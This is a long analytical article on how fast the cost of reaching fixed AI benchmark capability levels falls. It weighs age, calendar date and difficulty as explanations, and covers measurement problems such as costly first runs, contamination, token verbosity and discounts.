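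Smooth curves fit a series like this poorly, and the measured rate of decline depends heavily on the method. Suppose the cost of a level stays at $1 for five quarters and drops to 2 cents in the sixth. The rate of decline is zero if measured just before the drop, and 14x a year if measured from the first observation to the last. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all seven quarterly costs gives 5.3x a year. The 14x figure is close to the study's overall average, although the cost never fell steadily at anything like that rate.

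The timing of the price drops also conflicts with the pattern of slower decline with age. The FrontierMath levels of early 2025 got cheaper slowly at first and quickly once they were more than a year old, as did GPT-4 level performance on MMLU. Prices can still fall more slowly with age on average across many levels, some of which drop early and some late, but that average is a poor predictor of what one level will cost next quarter.

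OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of its problems. If the lower cost in 2026 came from an OpenAI model, that access could have contributed to the drop.

### How much evidence there is at two years

For a level to be two years old when the study appeared in September 2026, some model must have reached it by September 2024. This rules out much of the data. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems, so practically none of its levels were old enough. The main GPQA Diamond series is also too young, because OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored below the 81.25% threshold when it was released in September 2024. The 75% level in the o3 example was only around 20 months old, counting from January 2025.

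The direct evidence at two years must therefore come from lower scores on GPQA Diamond and early levels on the other benchmarks. Models without extended reasoning were the first to reach nearly all of these levels. The estimate for new levels draws on a wider range of scores, including difficult ones that only reasoning models can reach. A regression can partly make up for the shortage of old levels by assuming that the rate changes smoothly with age, so that younger levels also inform the estimate at two years. But the result then depends on whether the assumed curve is right.

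The number of levels also overstates the amount of information, because the same model often sets the cost of many neighbouring scores. A cheap model that gets 76% on GPQA Diamond lowers the cost of the 74%, 75% and 76% levels on the same day, so these three series are nearly identical. One model can also affect several benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna came out at about the time the FrontierMath costs dropped, so the steep declines on the two benchmarks may share a cause.

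Errors in the scores add to the uncertainty, because a model counts towards a level only if it reaches the threshold. Epoch AI tests most models 16 times when it runs GPQA Diamond itself, which reduces the role of chance, but differences in test conditions can matter more. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The model would be a candidate for the cheapest way to reach 60% only if Anthropic's score were used.

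Roodman and Bye consider their numbers reasonably representative but warn readers not to treat them as exact. Small errors in the quarterly rate change the annual factor most for new levels, where a fall of 64% a quarter is 60x a year and a fall of 68% is 95x. At two years, the same error of two percentage points either way gives a range of only 4.2x to 5.3x. The slowdown would remain even if the rate for new levels were far below 75x a year. For that rate to match the 4.7x at two years, the quarterly fall for new levels would have to be less than half the published figure.

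### Evidence from coding benchmarks

*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also compared many levels. It used data up to August 2025 from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, to find the cheapest model at each accuracy level from 5% to 55%. It then scaled each level's cost to start at 1 so that levels of different difficulty could share one chart.

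The estimated halving time depended on how the regression treated errors in the data. Ordinary least squares, which assumes that all the scatter is in the variable being predicted, gave 2.37 months, or a 33x decline per year. Swapping the two variables gave 1.67 months, or 146x per year. The main result came from Deming regression, which allows for scatter in both variables and gave 1.99 months, or 65x per year. The choice of regression therefore changed the annual factor more than fourfold on the same models and scores.

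The main estimate of 65x a year is close to Roodman's 75x for new levels, but it assumes a single halving time, so it can't show a slowdown. In the same analysis, costs often fell more than 100-fold over two years. Halving every two months would cut them about 4,000-fold in that time, while a 100-fold fall requires only 10x a year. Costs for the older levels therefore probably didn't keep falling at the fitted rate for the whole period. The analysis also used Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, as a check. Most of the available results covered little more than a year, which is long enough to confirm a fast early decline but too short to show what happens at two years.

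### Benchmark questions and finished work

All these rates describe the cheapest model that can reach a score, but most customers' spending changes differently. Zhu found that the price per completed task stopped falling during the period he could measure, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. This is compatible with Roodman's result, because many customers move to more capable models that use more tokens instead of buying the same score for less.

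In a related objection, a reader commenting on the summary by Roodman and Bye points out that the cost of finished work also includes failed attempts, the software around the model, and the people who check the output. The commenter expects that total to fall much more slowly than 13x a year. This limits what the study can show about the cost of finished work, but it doesn't affect the comparison between new and old levels, since both use the same measure.

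A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the data begin in 2023, so no capability level could reach the age of two before 2025. The slower price decline at that age may therefore partly reflect the period in which it was measured.

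## Does age explain the change in rate, or the calendar date, or the difficulty of the level?

Prices fall 75x a year for new levels and 4.7x a year for two-year-old ones. That gap could reflect age, difficulty, a change in the market between 2023 and 2026, or some mixture. Developers reached the two-year-old levels when models were weaker, so on any one benchmark those levels are also easier. In Roodman's data, prices for two-year-old levels all come from 2025 or 2026, while prices for new levels come from the whole period.

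### Why a regression can't separate them

The calendar date of a price is the date when a model first reached the level plus the level's age, so any two of these determine the third. A model first reached GPT-4's level on MMLU in March 2023, so any price for that level at age two is from March 2025. Within one benchmark, a level's difficulty also closely tracks the date it was first reached, because developers reach 50% before they reach 60%.

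The invented numbers below show the problem. Each entry is the annual factor by which a level got cheaper in that year.

| Level | First reached | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | January 2022 | 8x | 4x | 2x |
| Medium | January 2023 | 16x | 8x | 4x |
| Hard | January 2024 | 32x | 16x | 8x |

Age can explain all nine numbers if every level gets 32 times cheaper in its first year and that factor halves with each further year of age. The numbers fit equally well if age has no effect, each step up in difficulty doubles the factor, and the factor halves for all levels each calendar year. With data from 2024 alone, difficulty could explain the numbers without the market-wide slowdown.

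In symbols, let r be the log rate, a the level's age, t the calendar date and c the date of first arrival, which stands in for difficulty. A regression with a linear effect of each is

r = α − βa + γt + δc.

Because t = c + a, the quantity t − a − c is always zero, and adding any multiple k of it leaves every prediction unchanged:

r = α − (β + k)a + (γ + k)t + (δ − k)c.

In the table, the age explanation has β = 0.69 (the natural log of 2) and no other effects. Setting k = −0.69 turns it into the difficulty explanation, with γ = −0.69 and δ = 0.69. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations, since the identity holds for every price of every level.

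The choice of explanation matters when developers reach a new level earlier or later than expected. Suppose they need until January 2027 to reach a level only one step above Hard. Under the age explanation, that level would get 32 times cheaper in 2027 because it is new, while under the difficulty explanation it would get 8 times cheaper because the market has slowed by half three times since 2024.

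The date effect can also bias the measured age effect. If prices across the market fell faster in 2025 and 2026 than before, prices for the two-year-old levels in Roodman's data fell faster too, and the true slowdown with age is larger than the measured one. If prices across the market fell more slowly in those years, the date explains part of the measured slowdown.

### Did the whole market change speed?

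In Epoch AI's March 2025 analysis, the fastest-falling price series all began after January 2024. To test for a date effect, Epoch AI removed all prices from before that month and refitted the lines. For a level that dates from 2022 or 2023, this leaves only the later part of its life, so the fitted rate should be lower if prices fall more slowly with age. Instead, the median rate across all levels rose from 50x to 200x, and Epoch AI reported increases even at levels that models had reached before 2024. It concluded that price declines had recently accelerated across levels and benchmarks.

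The individual series are more mixed than the median. Refitting the lines to Epoch AI's published prices gives medians of 47x and 195x, close to the reported ones. After the cut, 19 series still have at least four entries.

| When models first reached the level | Series | Effect of dropping prices from before 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | None, because they have no earlier prices |
| November 2023 | 5 | Rate rises in all five |
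| November 2021 to June 2023 | 9 | Rate rises in five, falls in four |

The five levels from November 2023 each lose only one entry, the $15 price of GPT-4 Turbo. Dropping it raises the fitted rate for a 50% score on GPQA Diamond from 47x to about 900x a year. These levels were already six months old at their next entry, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of ageing.

The nine older levels provide the best test, and they split almost evenly between faster and slower price declines. The rate of decline for GPT-3.5 level on MMLU rose from 16x to 23x a year, while the rate for GPT-3 level fell from 12x to about 3.5x. The rate for a score of 44% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 18x to about 4x. Price declines did speed up in 2024 at some older levels, as the steep late fall at GPT-4 level also suggests, but not at all of them, so the fourfold rise in the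 median overstates the change.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, dates the change more precisely. Du collected 62 prices of well-known models between 2020 and 2026 and searched for the date at which splitting the trend line in two most improves the fit, which was 1 May 2024. That month OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens. Du interprets the date as the point when competition replaced technology as the main cause of price cuts. The statistical support is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.005 suggests, because the ordinary test assumes that the researcher picked the date in advance, and Du found it by searching the data. Only 16 of the prices come from before the break.

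Du also estimated how much the quality per dollar of the most efficient models improved. It rose 2.9-fold from early 2023 to early 2024 and 4.1-fold over the rest of 2024, but did not improve from late 2024 to late 2025. At face value, this would mean that prices fell slowly in 2025 for levels of any age, including those that turned two that year. But the measure divides a quality score of at most 100 by the price, so a weak model at a very low price can beat a strong one. In March 2026, two of 318 models counted as fully efficient, and both cost one cent per million tokens. The lack of improvement after late 2024 may mean only that nobody undercut the cheapest models on sale.

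Other evidence for 2025 and 2026 conflicts. Zhu's index of token prices at constant capability fell by 55% between January and December 2025, with an uncertainty interval of 20% to 74%, but didn't fall from January to July 2026. Benjamin Dichter's August 2026 article for CatalystNeuro, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, reports a steep and accelerating decline over the same months. Dichter compared each model's measured cost per task with its score on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index averages nine evaluations and gives about a third of the weight to multi-step work by AI agents. A given score cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. The cost of one score fell from $1.22 per task in February to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months that would exceed 3,000-fold if the pace continued for a year.

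These results can both be right. Zhu's index measures token prices across the whole range of models, whereas CatalystNeuro tracks the lowest cost of finishing a task. Cheap models that need fewer tokens would lower the cost per task without changing the token index. Roodman's measure is closer to cost per task. If that cost was falling faster in 2026, the slowdown he found at two years happened despite that acceleration, and the effect of age is stronger than it looks.

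Dichter's evidence for acceleration can't separate age from calendar date, though, because his examples all use new levels of capability. He describes a project that reads about ten thousand scientific papers with a model. It would have cost several thousand dollars in March, and by August it cost a little over a hundred, at a level of capability that no model had offered a year earlier. If the age explanation is right, the price of such a new level should be falling very fast anyway. To show that the market changed, he would need old levels whose prices also began falling faster in 2026.

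### Levels of the same age at the same time

Comparing levels of the same age over the same dates rules out both age and date as explanations for differences in rate. Epoch AI's tables allow this comparison because on one day in March 2023, GPT-4 became the first model to reach particular scores on several benchmarks. The table gives the lowest price for each of eight levels at the start of 2024 and at the end of the data. HumanEval tests programming, and the Arena rating is based on users' votes.

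| Level | First reached | Price, 1 Jan 2024 | Price, 5 Feb 2025 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU 43.9% | 20 Nov 2021 | $0.20 | $0.07 | 2.6x |
| MMLU 64.8% | 30 Nov 2022 | $0.75 | $0.07 | 8.7x |
| MMLU 68% | 6 Mar 2023 | $0.75 | $0.07 | 8.7x |
| HumanEval 67% | 14 Mar 2023 | $0.75 | $0.10 | 6.3x |
| MMLU 86% | 14 Mar 2023 | $15.00 | $0.18 | 56x |
| GPQA Diamond 33% | 14 Mar 2023 | $15.00 | $0.12 | 81x |
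| Arena rating 1,186 | 14 Mar 2023 | $15.00 | $0.07 | 130x |
| GPQA Diamond 50% | 6 Nov 2023 | $15.00 | $0.12 | 81x |

The prices of the four levels that GPT-4 reached on 14 March 2023 fell by between 6x and 130x a year. Neither age nor the state of the market can explain this twentyfold difference, because both were the same for all four levels. Similarly, models first scored 68% and 86% on MMLU only eight days apart, but over the same thirteen months the price of scoring 86% fell by 56x a year, while the price of scoring 68% fell by 8.7x a year.

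Prices fell more slowly for levels that no cheap model could yet match. Three months after GPT-4's release, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored above 67% on HumanEval, at less than a tenth of the price, and by November 2023 the price of that score had fallen 50-fold. No model that cheap could yet match GPT-4's scores on MMLU or GPQA Diamond, and the price of those scores did not fall steeply until 2024. Levels of the same age can therefore be at quite different points in their price decline.

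How fast a level's price fell is much more closely related to its price at the start of 2024 than to its age. The level at $0.20 fell 2.6x a year, those at $0.75 fell 6x to 9x, and those at $15 fell 56x or more. This is partly arithmetic, because a handful of cheap models ended up setting the price of all eight levels, at 7 to 18 cents, so the expensive levels had further to fall. But besides age, date and difficulty, the gap between a level's price and that of the cheapest models on the market may also explain the change in rate. Old levels have usually had time to come close to that floor, so a slowdown near the floor would look like a slowdown with age.

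The three long MMLU series fit the idea that prices fall more slowly once they are low. The price of GPT-3 level performance began to fall slowly once it reached $0.20. The decline for GPT-3.5 level slowed at about $0.13, if May 2024 is the right place to divide its series, and the price of GPT-4 level had reached $0.18 before its apparently slower decline after February 2025. The levels were 24, 17 and 23 months old at those points, so age describes the pattern about equally well. The HumanEval level is more informative because it became cheap at a younger age. Its price was already among the slow-falling ones at $0.75, when the level was less than ten months old.

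### Do harder levels get cheaper faster?

Difficulty is the hardest of the three explanations to test, because few comparisons hold other factors constant. In an analysis on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues sorted models into three bands by their MMLU-Pro score. Within each band, they fitted a trend to the models that set a new record for the lowest price. Across all models, prices fell far faster in the top band than in the lower ones. Among open-weight models, this difference mostly disappeared, and prices fell 7x to 28x a year depending on the band, with a geometric mean of 11.8x.

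If hard levels naturally got cheaper faster, for instance because developers have more room to improve the models that reach them, open-weight models should show the same gradient. They barely do, which suggests that the cause is specific to proprietary prices. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that competition brought down high initial prices at the top levels. They also suggest that age could explain the gradient, because their records for the low bands may start after the steepest part of the decline. Older data might show the same fast fall in those bands. They add that price declines across all models already seemed to be slowing toward the open-weight rate.

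The similar open-weight rates across bands also count against the age explanation. Lower bands are older, so if technology caused a slowdown with age, their prices should have fallen more slowly. But the evidence is thin. The study used prices from May to July 2025 for all models, including old ones, and plotted them at each model's release date, so the trends leave out price cuts to existing models. The rates also range from 7x to 28x a year, a fourfold difference. Results on other benchmarks were similar but noisier, and the top band on GPQA Diamond contained only two models.

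Zhu compares two fixed levels of capability over a later period. Up to July 2026, the lowest token price fell about 1.6x a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and about 2.3x a year among models above the 75th percentile. The dates are the same for both levels, so changes in the market over time can't explain the difference. Either difficulty or age could, because the higher level was probably also the younger one. The 2.3x estimate is also fragile. It ranges from 1.2x to 4.3x a year depending on how the capability scale treats uncertainty in the scores, and only seven models were above the 75th percentile in January 2025.

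Coding benchmarks add little on this point. The WeirdML analysis fitted a single line to all the accuracy levels instead of estimating a rate for each. The levels' cost curves don't coincide when they start from the same value, so the rates do differ, but many levels share the same cheapest models, and the order of the curves depends on a few release dates. The cost of reaching the level GPT-4 set in June 2023 fell more than 400-fold by August 2025, from about $0.60 a task to $0.0014. That is about 16x a year, well below the fitted line's 65x, but this level is both one of the oldest in the data and one of the easier ones, so it can't separate the effect of age from that of difficulty. On Aider Polyglot, the halving time ranges from 1.0 to 2.4 months depending on the type of regression, which corresponds to anything from 31x to over 3,000x a year, so only very large differences between levels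 would be detectable.

### What would isolate the effect of age

A researcher can isolate the effect of age by assuming that one of the other effects is zero. If the calendar date has no effect on the rate, the researcher can follow each level through time and see whether its price falls more slowly. If difficulty has no effect, the researcher can compare old and new levels on the same date. Neither assumption looks safe, because price declines sped up at many levels in 2024, and the rates of the March 2023 levels differ too much for the kind of level to be irrelevant.

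A weaker assumption is that the date matters only through measurable things, such as the price of chip time, the number of companies selling models at a level, and the lowest price of any model on sale. A regression could then include those measurements in place of the date. Unlike the date, they don't equal arrival date plus age, so the identity that blocks the ordinary regression no longer applies. The result would depend on having found the right measurements. If the regression left out another change over the period, such as a change in investors' willingness to fund losses, its effect would end up in the estimate for age.

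Abrupt changes are easier to attribute than gradual ones, because the algebra above hides only straight-line trends and leaves bends visible. If prices at every level start falling faster in May 2024, whatever the level's age, the cause lies in the market. If the decline at each level slows about two years after that level's own starting date, the cause is age or something that comes with it. The MMLU series fit the second pattern somewhat better, since the decline slowed in December 2023 for GPT-3 level, around May 2024 for GPT-3.5 level and no earlier than February 2025 for GPT-4 level. However, three levels on one benchmark are too few to rule out coincidence, and the price floor also explains these dates.

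The best data would follow several levels of similar difficulty but different ages over the same dates. One benchmark isn't enough, because its scores of similar difficulty are first reached at about the same time. To match levels across benchmarks, researchers would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on when a level was first reached, such as the size of the smallest model that reaches it or the time a human expert needs for the questions. Some skills came late because developers had not trained for them, so a score that even a small model can reach may still be new. If the price of such a level falls as fast as the prices of other new levels, age matters more than difficulty. Age matters less if the price falls as slowly as it does for older levels of the same difficulty. The matched levels should also start at similar prices, to separate the effect of age from that of the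 price floor.

Roodman and Bye link to the data and code behind the five-benchmark study, so other researchers could try this with existing prices. Another test will be possible after January 2027, when the 75% level on GPQA Diamond, whose cost had fallen 725-fold by mid-2026, will be two years old. This level is much harder than those that have supplied the evidence at that age so far. If its cost then falls by only about 4.7x a year while the cost of newer levels keeps falling much faster, difficulty becomes a less likely explanation for the slowdown. If the cost of newer levels also starts to fall more slowly in the same months, the market is the more likely cause.

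## How far do the measuring methods create or hide a slowdown?

Measurement errors can exaggerate or hide a slowdown. Expensive first runs exaggerate it by making the early price fall look too steep, and a shortage of very small products does so by making the late fall look too shallow. Leaked benchmark questions and verbose cheap models tend to hide it.

### Expensive first runs

The first model to reach a score often uses more reasoning than it needs, because developers who want a record let it reason at length before anyone knows whether a shorter run would do as well. Gundlach and colleagues mention that OpenAI's breakthrough on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, reportedly cost $3,000 to run. A price series that starts with such a run will fall sharply once someone gets the same score with a cheaper setting, even if no company has changed its prices.

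Suppose a new model scores 80% with 20,000 tokens per question and 76% with 4,000. If evaluators first test only the long setting, the recorded price of the 75% level will be five times its true price. When they add the short setting a quarter later, the recorded price will drop fivefold on top of any real fall. A real fall of 47% would appear as 89%.

On the two paths calculated earlier from Roodman's rates, a new level gets 29 to 37 times cheaper in its first year, while a two-year-old level gets only 4.7 times cheaper a year. Starting costs would have to be recorded at six to eight times their true value to explain the whole difference. If they were recorded at double their true value, a new level would still get roughly 15 to 19 times cheaper in its first year.

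Roodman's method should remove part of this error. Zhu describes it as finding the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. That helps only if evaluators ran the first model at several settings. In the FrontierMath comparison, for example, Epoch AI ran o4-mini at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at low effort. Some of the ninefold fall in tokens may come from the choice of setting, although o4-mini might not have reached 27% with less effort.

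The older token prices show little sign of a first-model effect. Epoch AI's March 2025 tables contain 21 price series, none of which includes reasoning models. In 15 of them, the price fell more slowly between the first two entries than over the rest of the series, so leaving out the first model would make the measured decline faster. These 15 cases aren't independent, because nine of the slow first steps are OpenAI's moves from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo or from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o.

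According to Du, the price premium of early reasoning models over other models shrank from 83x to 0.51x within two quarters, a relative fall of about 160-fold, mainly because of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Customers did face the high early prices, so this is a fall in markups more than a measuring error. But it happened once, when a new type of model met its first competitor, so an average rate of decline that includes it may overstate how fast prices will fall for the next new level.

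### Old levels and the bottom of the price list

The cheapest product on sale often scores far above what an old level requires. The last prices in Epoch AI's 21 series come from five models, and two of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Microsoft's Phi 4, account for 15 of the 21.

| Level | First reached | Last model in the series | Its score | Points above the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU 43.9% | November 2021 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 75% | 31 |
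| MMLU 64.8% | November 2022 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 75% | 10 |
| MMLU 86% | March 2023 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 2 |
| MATH-500 44% | June 2023 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 70% | 26 |
| MATH-500 79% | May 2024 | Phi 4 | 81% | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond 56% | June 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62% | 6 |

The last prices in the older series are therefore the lowest listed prices, and the level could be much cheaper to reach. In July 2024 the cheapest model with GPT-3 level performance was Llama 3.1 8B, at $0.10. Two months later it was Llama 3.2 3B, at $0.08. The newer model had over 60% fewer parameters (3 billion instead of 8 billion), but its price was only 20% lower. If the price had fallen in proportion to model size, it would have been less than $0.04, and the decline from December 2023 to September 2024 would have been 7.8x a year instead of 3.1x. The 7.8x figure is probably too high, since some costs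 of running a service don't shrink with the model.

Another way to gauge the surplus is to divide each price by the model's score, which gives a price per correct answer if the models use similar numbers of tokens. For GPT-3 level performance, this raises the rate of decline between December 2023 and October 2024 from 3.5x to 6.3x a year. MMLU questions have four options, so a model can score 25% by guessing. Counting only the score above 25% raises the rate for this period to about 10x. The rate in the faster period before it hardly changes, from 40x to 42x, because GPT-3 and Llama 2 7B had nearly the same score. The slowdown is therefore much smaller after these adjustments, but it doesn't disappear.

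The slowdown at the bottom of the price list is real for buyers. A customer who needs only GPT-3's score gains nothing from a model that answers more questions correctly, and can't save money with a smaller model that nobody sells. But the slowdown doesn't show that developers can no longer reach that score with less computation.

Missing test results can also create an apparent slowdown. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* uses coding data from Aider Polyglot, which lacks results for many small, cheap models that could probably reach the lower scores for less. Evaluators have little reason to run new small models on tests of old capabilities, so the recorded price of an old level can stay the same while the true price falls. Rounding also matters when prices are only a few cents. Using 6.56 cents instead of 7 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B raises the later rate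 of decline for GPT-3-level capability from 3.5x to 3.8x a year.

### Zhu's price index

Zhu's index, which tracks the whole market at constant capability, uses prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026, mostly from archived web pages. To compare models, Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate for each of 782 models. Zhu had both a price and a capability estimate for 500 models.

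The capability scale comes from educational testing, where examiners face the same problem of comparing pupils who took different exams. For a model with capability θ and a benchmark with difficulty d,

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − d) + error,

where s is the model's score as a fraction and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks with enough scores from both before and after July 2024 link the older and newer models. Zhu then fitted the posted prices p with

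ln(p) = α + βθ + δₜ + error.

Here β is the extra price that goes with extra capability. δₜ is the effect of the month, and its change from one month to the next is the price change at constant capability. Zhu repeated the regression in overlapping 13-month windows so that β could change over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7x. That is a log rate of 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. The average posted price rose over the same 18 months, at a log rate of 0.07 a year. The index still fell because the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations, which is equivalent in the regression to a price fall of 0.58 a year. Subtracting the 0.07 rise leaves 0.51.

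These figures come from the November 2026 revision. The August version reported a fall of 0.73 a year, and the revision gives the same figure, against 0.10 for existing models, if the period includes August 2026. Zhu took prices from live pages only for that month. Of July's 295 listings in the index, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Yet the median price change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both months. The large fall in August therefore reflects the change of source, and 0.51 is the better figure.

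### Why the whole market gets cheaper more slowly than the cheapest model

Part of the gap between 1.7x a year and Roodman's 13x arises because the first tracks an average price and the second a minimum. Suppose ten equally capable models all cost $1 and an eleventh arrives at 10 cents. The minimum price of that level falls by 90%, but the average log price falls by only ln(10)/11 ≈ 0.21, equivalent to a 19% fall in the geometric mean price. The expensive models stay in the average even if no careful buyer would choose them.

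But averaging can't explain everything, because even the price of the cheapest model above each of Zhu's two capability thresholds fell only 1.6x and 2.3x a year. Several models were already above each threshold in January 2025, so Zhu's series begin after the first seller had lost its monopoly, whereas Roodman's estimate for new levels includes that earlier stage. Zhu's series also use token prices instead of the cost per question.

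The choice of models also affects the measured rate. Zhu had 2025 usage data for 56 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to different providers. For this group, a simpler version of the index fell at a log rate of 1.94 a year, or about 7x. When Zhu weighted the models by their share of tokens, the rate rose to 3.07, or about 22x, with an interval from 5.5x to 58x. In this group, at least, the prices of the most heavily used models fell much faster than the market-wide index.

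None of these versions tracks how old a capability level is. A market-wide index can therefore fall slowly while prices at new levels fall very fast, so a low rate in the index isn't evidence that price declines slow as a level ages.

### Leaked questions

Benchmark questions and answers circulate online and can end up in training data. A small model that has seen them may reach an old score without matching the older, larger model in practical use. This contamination makes the late part of a price series fall too fast, which hides a slowdown. Epoch AI warns that developers may have trained some models to score well on the benchmarks, according to 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

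Zhu looked for signs of contamination in the ten linking benchmarks by testing whether each one behaves differently for models from different years, after allowing for the models' overall capability. Six of the nine benchmarks with enough data did, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the main sources of the long price series. The test can't prove that questions leaked, because models from different years also differ in ways unrelated to leaks. The most direct test would compare models from before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten benchmarks are older than nearly all the models.

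Dropping the six benchmarks hardly changes the ranking of the models (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.998), but it does change the estimated distances between models, and so the value of an improvement. The table gives annual log rates for three ways of handling uncertainty in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten benchmarks | Without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
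| Random draws from the plausible range (chosen in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Uncertain estimates pulled towards the average for their month of entry | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Best estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The difference is clear in the second and third rows. In the first row, its interval runs from −0.32 to 0.67, so the treatment Zhu chose in advance doesn't establish any effect. The calculation also applies to the whole market. Subtracting 0.40 to 0.51 from the log rate of a two-year-old level would lower its annual factor from 4.7x to about 3x. That would make the slowdown steeper, but nobody has shown that the error at that age is this large.

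Arena ratings are a partial check on contamination, because Arena users write their own prompts and no fixed set of answers can leak. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the first model in Epoch AI's data to reach both 68% on MMLU and an Arena rating of 1,106. The same six models, at the same prices, make up the whole MMLU series for that level and all but one entry of the Arena series. So contamination of MMLU can't have changed the price of that level much before October 2024, although Arena voters may reward a pleasant style as well as a correct answer.

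Leaked test questions are more likely to distort the price of a level when the cheapest model only just reaches it. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4's MMLU score by two points. If leaked questions had added more than two points to its score, it would not qualify, the last price for GPT-4 level would be $2.19 instead of $0.18, and the average decline would be 4.5x a year instead of 17x. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B exceeds GPT-3.5 level by ten points and GPT-3 level by 31. Such wide margins protect the price series against inflated scores, though they also make the cheapest product a poor guide to the lowest possible cost of an old level.

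Chance, like leakage, makes late price falls look too large. A model whose true score is slightly below the threshold will sometimes pass by luck, and a price series uses the cheapest model that passes. The more models there are near the threshold, the more likely it is that a cheap one passes by luck. In Zhu's data, the number of models above the lower threshold grew from 14 in January 2025 to 268 in July 2026, so this error grows as the capability level ages.

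### From token prices to correct answers

Token prices don't account for how many tokens a model uses. They miss the saving when developers train reasoning models to be more concise. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less verbose between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Token prices also exaggerate the saving when a small model reaches the same score by reasoning for longer. If the concise models come early in a price series and the verbose ones come late, both errors hide a slowdown.

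In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with the cost of running them on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of the 252 comparisons between pairs of models (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price of $3.50, adding input and output prices together, compared with $15.75 for GPT-5.2, but running all the tasks cost $643 on Gemini 3 Flash and $527 on GPT-5.2. A token-price series that moved from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Flash would therefore show a 4.5-fold fall, even though the customer's bill had risen by 22%.

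The main cause was the length of the reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash produced about 209 million reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 about 34 million. When Chen and colleagues left out the cost of these tokens, the average number of reversals per set of tasks dropped from 6.1 to 1.8. In a May revision with 12 sets of tasks, including work by AI agents, they found reversals in 32% of comparisons. In the most extreme case in both versions, the model with the lower listed price cost 28 times as much as the other.

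These comparisons don't hold accuracy constant, so they don't show how often a price series uses the wrong model for a given score, but they do show that the error can be as large as the price falls researchers want to measure. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* suggests that token prices can overstate the fall. Open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as proprietary ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. If a proprietary model sets the first price of a level and an open-weight model sets the price a year later, a 13-fold fall in the token price could mean only a 3.3- to 8.7-fold fall in the cost per question.

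Roodman's data use the cost per question, which avoids this problem. They don't count the cost of wrong answers, but that makes little difference at a fixed score. *Cost-of-pass*, the measure that Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed, divides the cost C of one attempt by the probability R of a correct answer:

cost-of-pass = C / R.

A model that costs one cent per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of two cents. This holds if attempts are independent and the customer can recognise a correct answer. If two models both succeed on 75% of questions, dividing each model's cost per attempt by 0.75 leaves the ratio of their costs unchanged.

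Erol and colleagues tracked the lowest cost-of-pass for each problem from May 2024 to February 2025. Gundlach and colleagues put the resulting declines at 24.5x a year on MATH-500, a halving every 2.6 months, and 3.23x a year on the harder competition problems of AIME 2024, a halving every seven months. At first sight, this contradicts the idea that prices fall fastest for the newest capabilities.

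Unlike a price series, the measure used by Erol and colleagues includes a human expert among the options, which could explain the result. A problem that no model can solve costs what the expert charges. Suppose an expert charges $15 a problem and a model solves nine problems out of ten for a cent each. The average cost is $1.51. If the model then becomes 100 times cheaper, the average falls only to $1.50, because nearly all of it is the expert's fee for the tenth problem. On a hard test such as AIME, the average can therefore fall slowly while the price of model answers falls fast. The expert's fee also limits the starting cost, which removes the most extreme first runs. The nine-month period is also too short to show how either rate changes with age.

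Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per completed task. In the November revision, Zhu withdraws the earlier finding that this price had stopped falling. Of three versions of the index, two rise by 0.31 and 0.79 a year in logs and one falls by 0.48, all with intervals that include zero.

The token counts are a weakness because Artificial Analysis measured them only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each model's count to all earlier months. The index also includes only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's data over the same period, so it can't be used to confirm or contradict Roodman's rates.

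### Discounts and subsidies

All the token-price series use list prices, and customers often pay less. Providers give discounts for repeated prompts, work that can wait and large contracts, but the contract terms are mostly confidential. Zhu found one model with three sets of prices at its release: its developer's discounted launch price, a different price on an aggregator's site and resellers' prices. List prices exaggerate the slowdown if discounts grow as a level ages, and hide it if discounts shrink.

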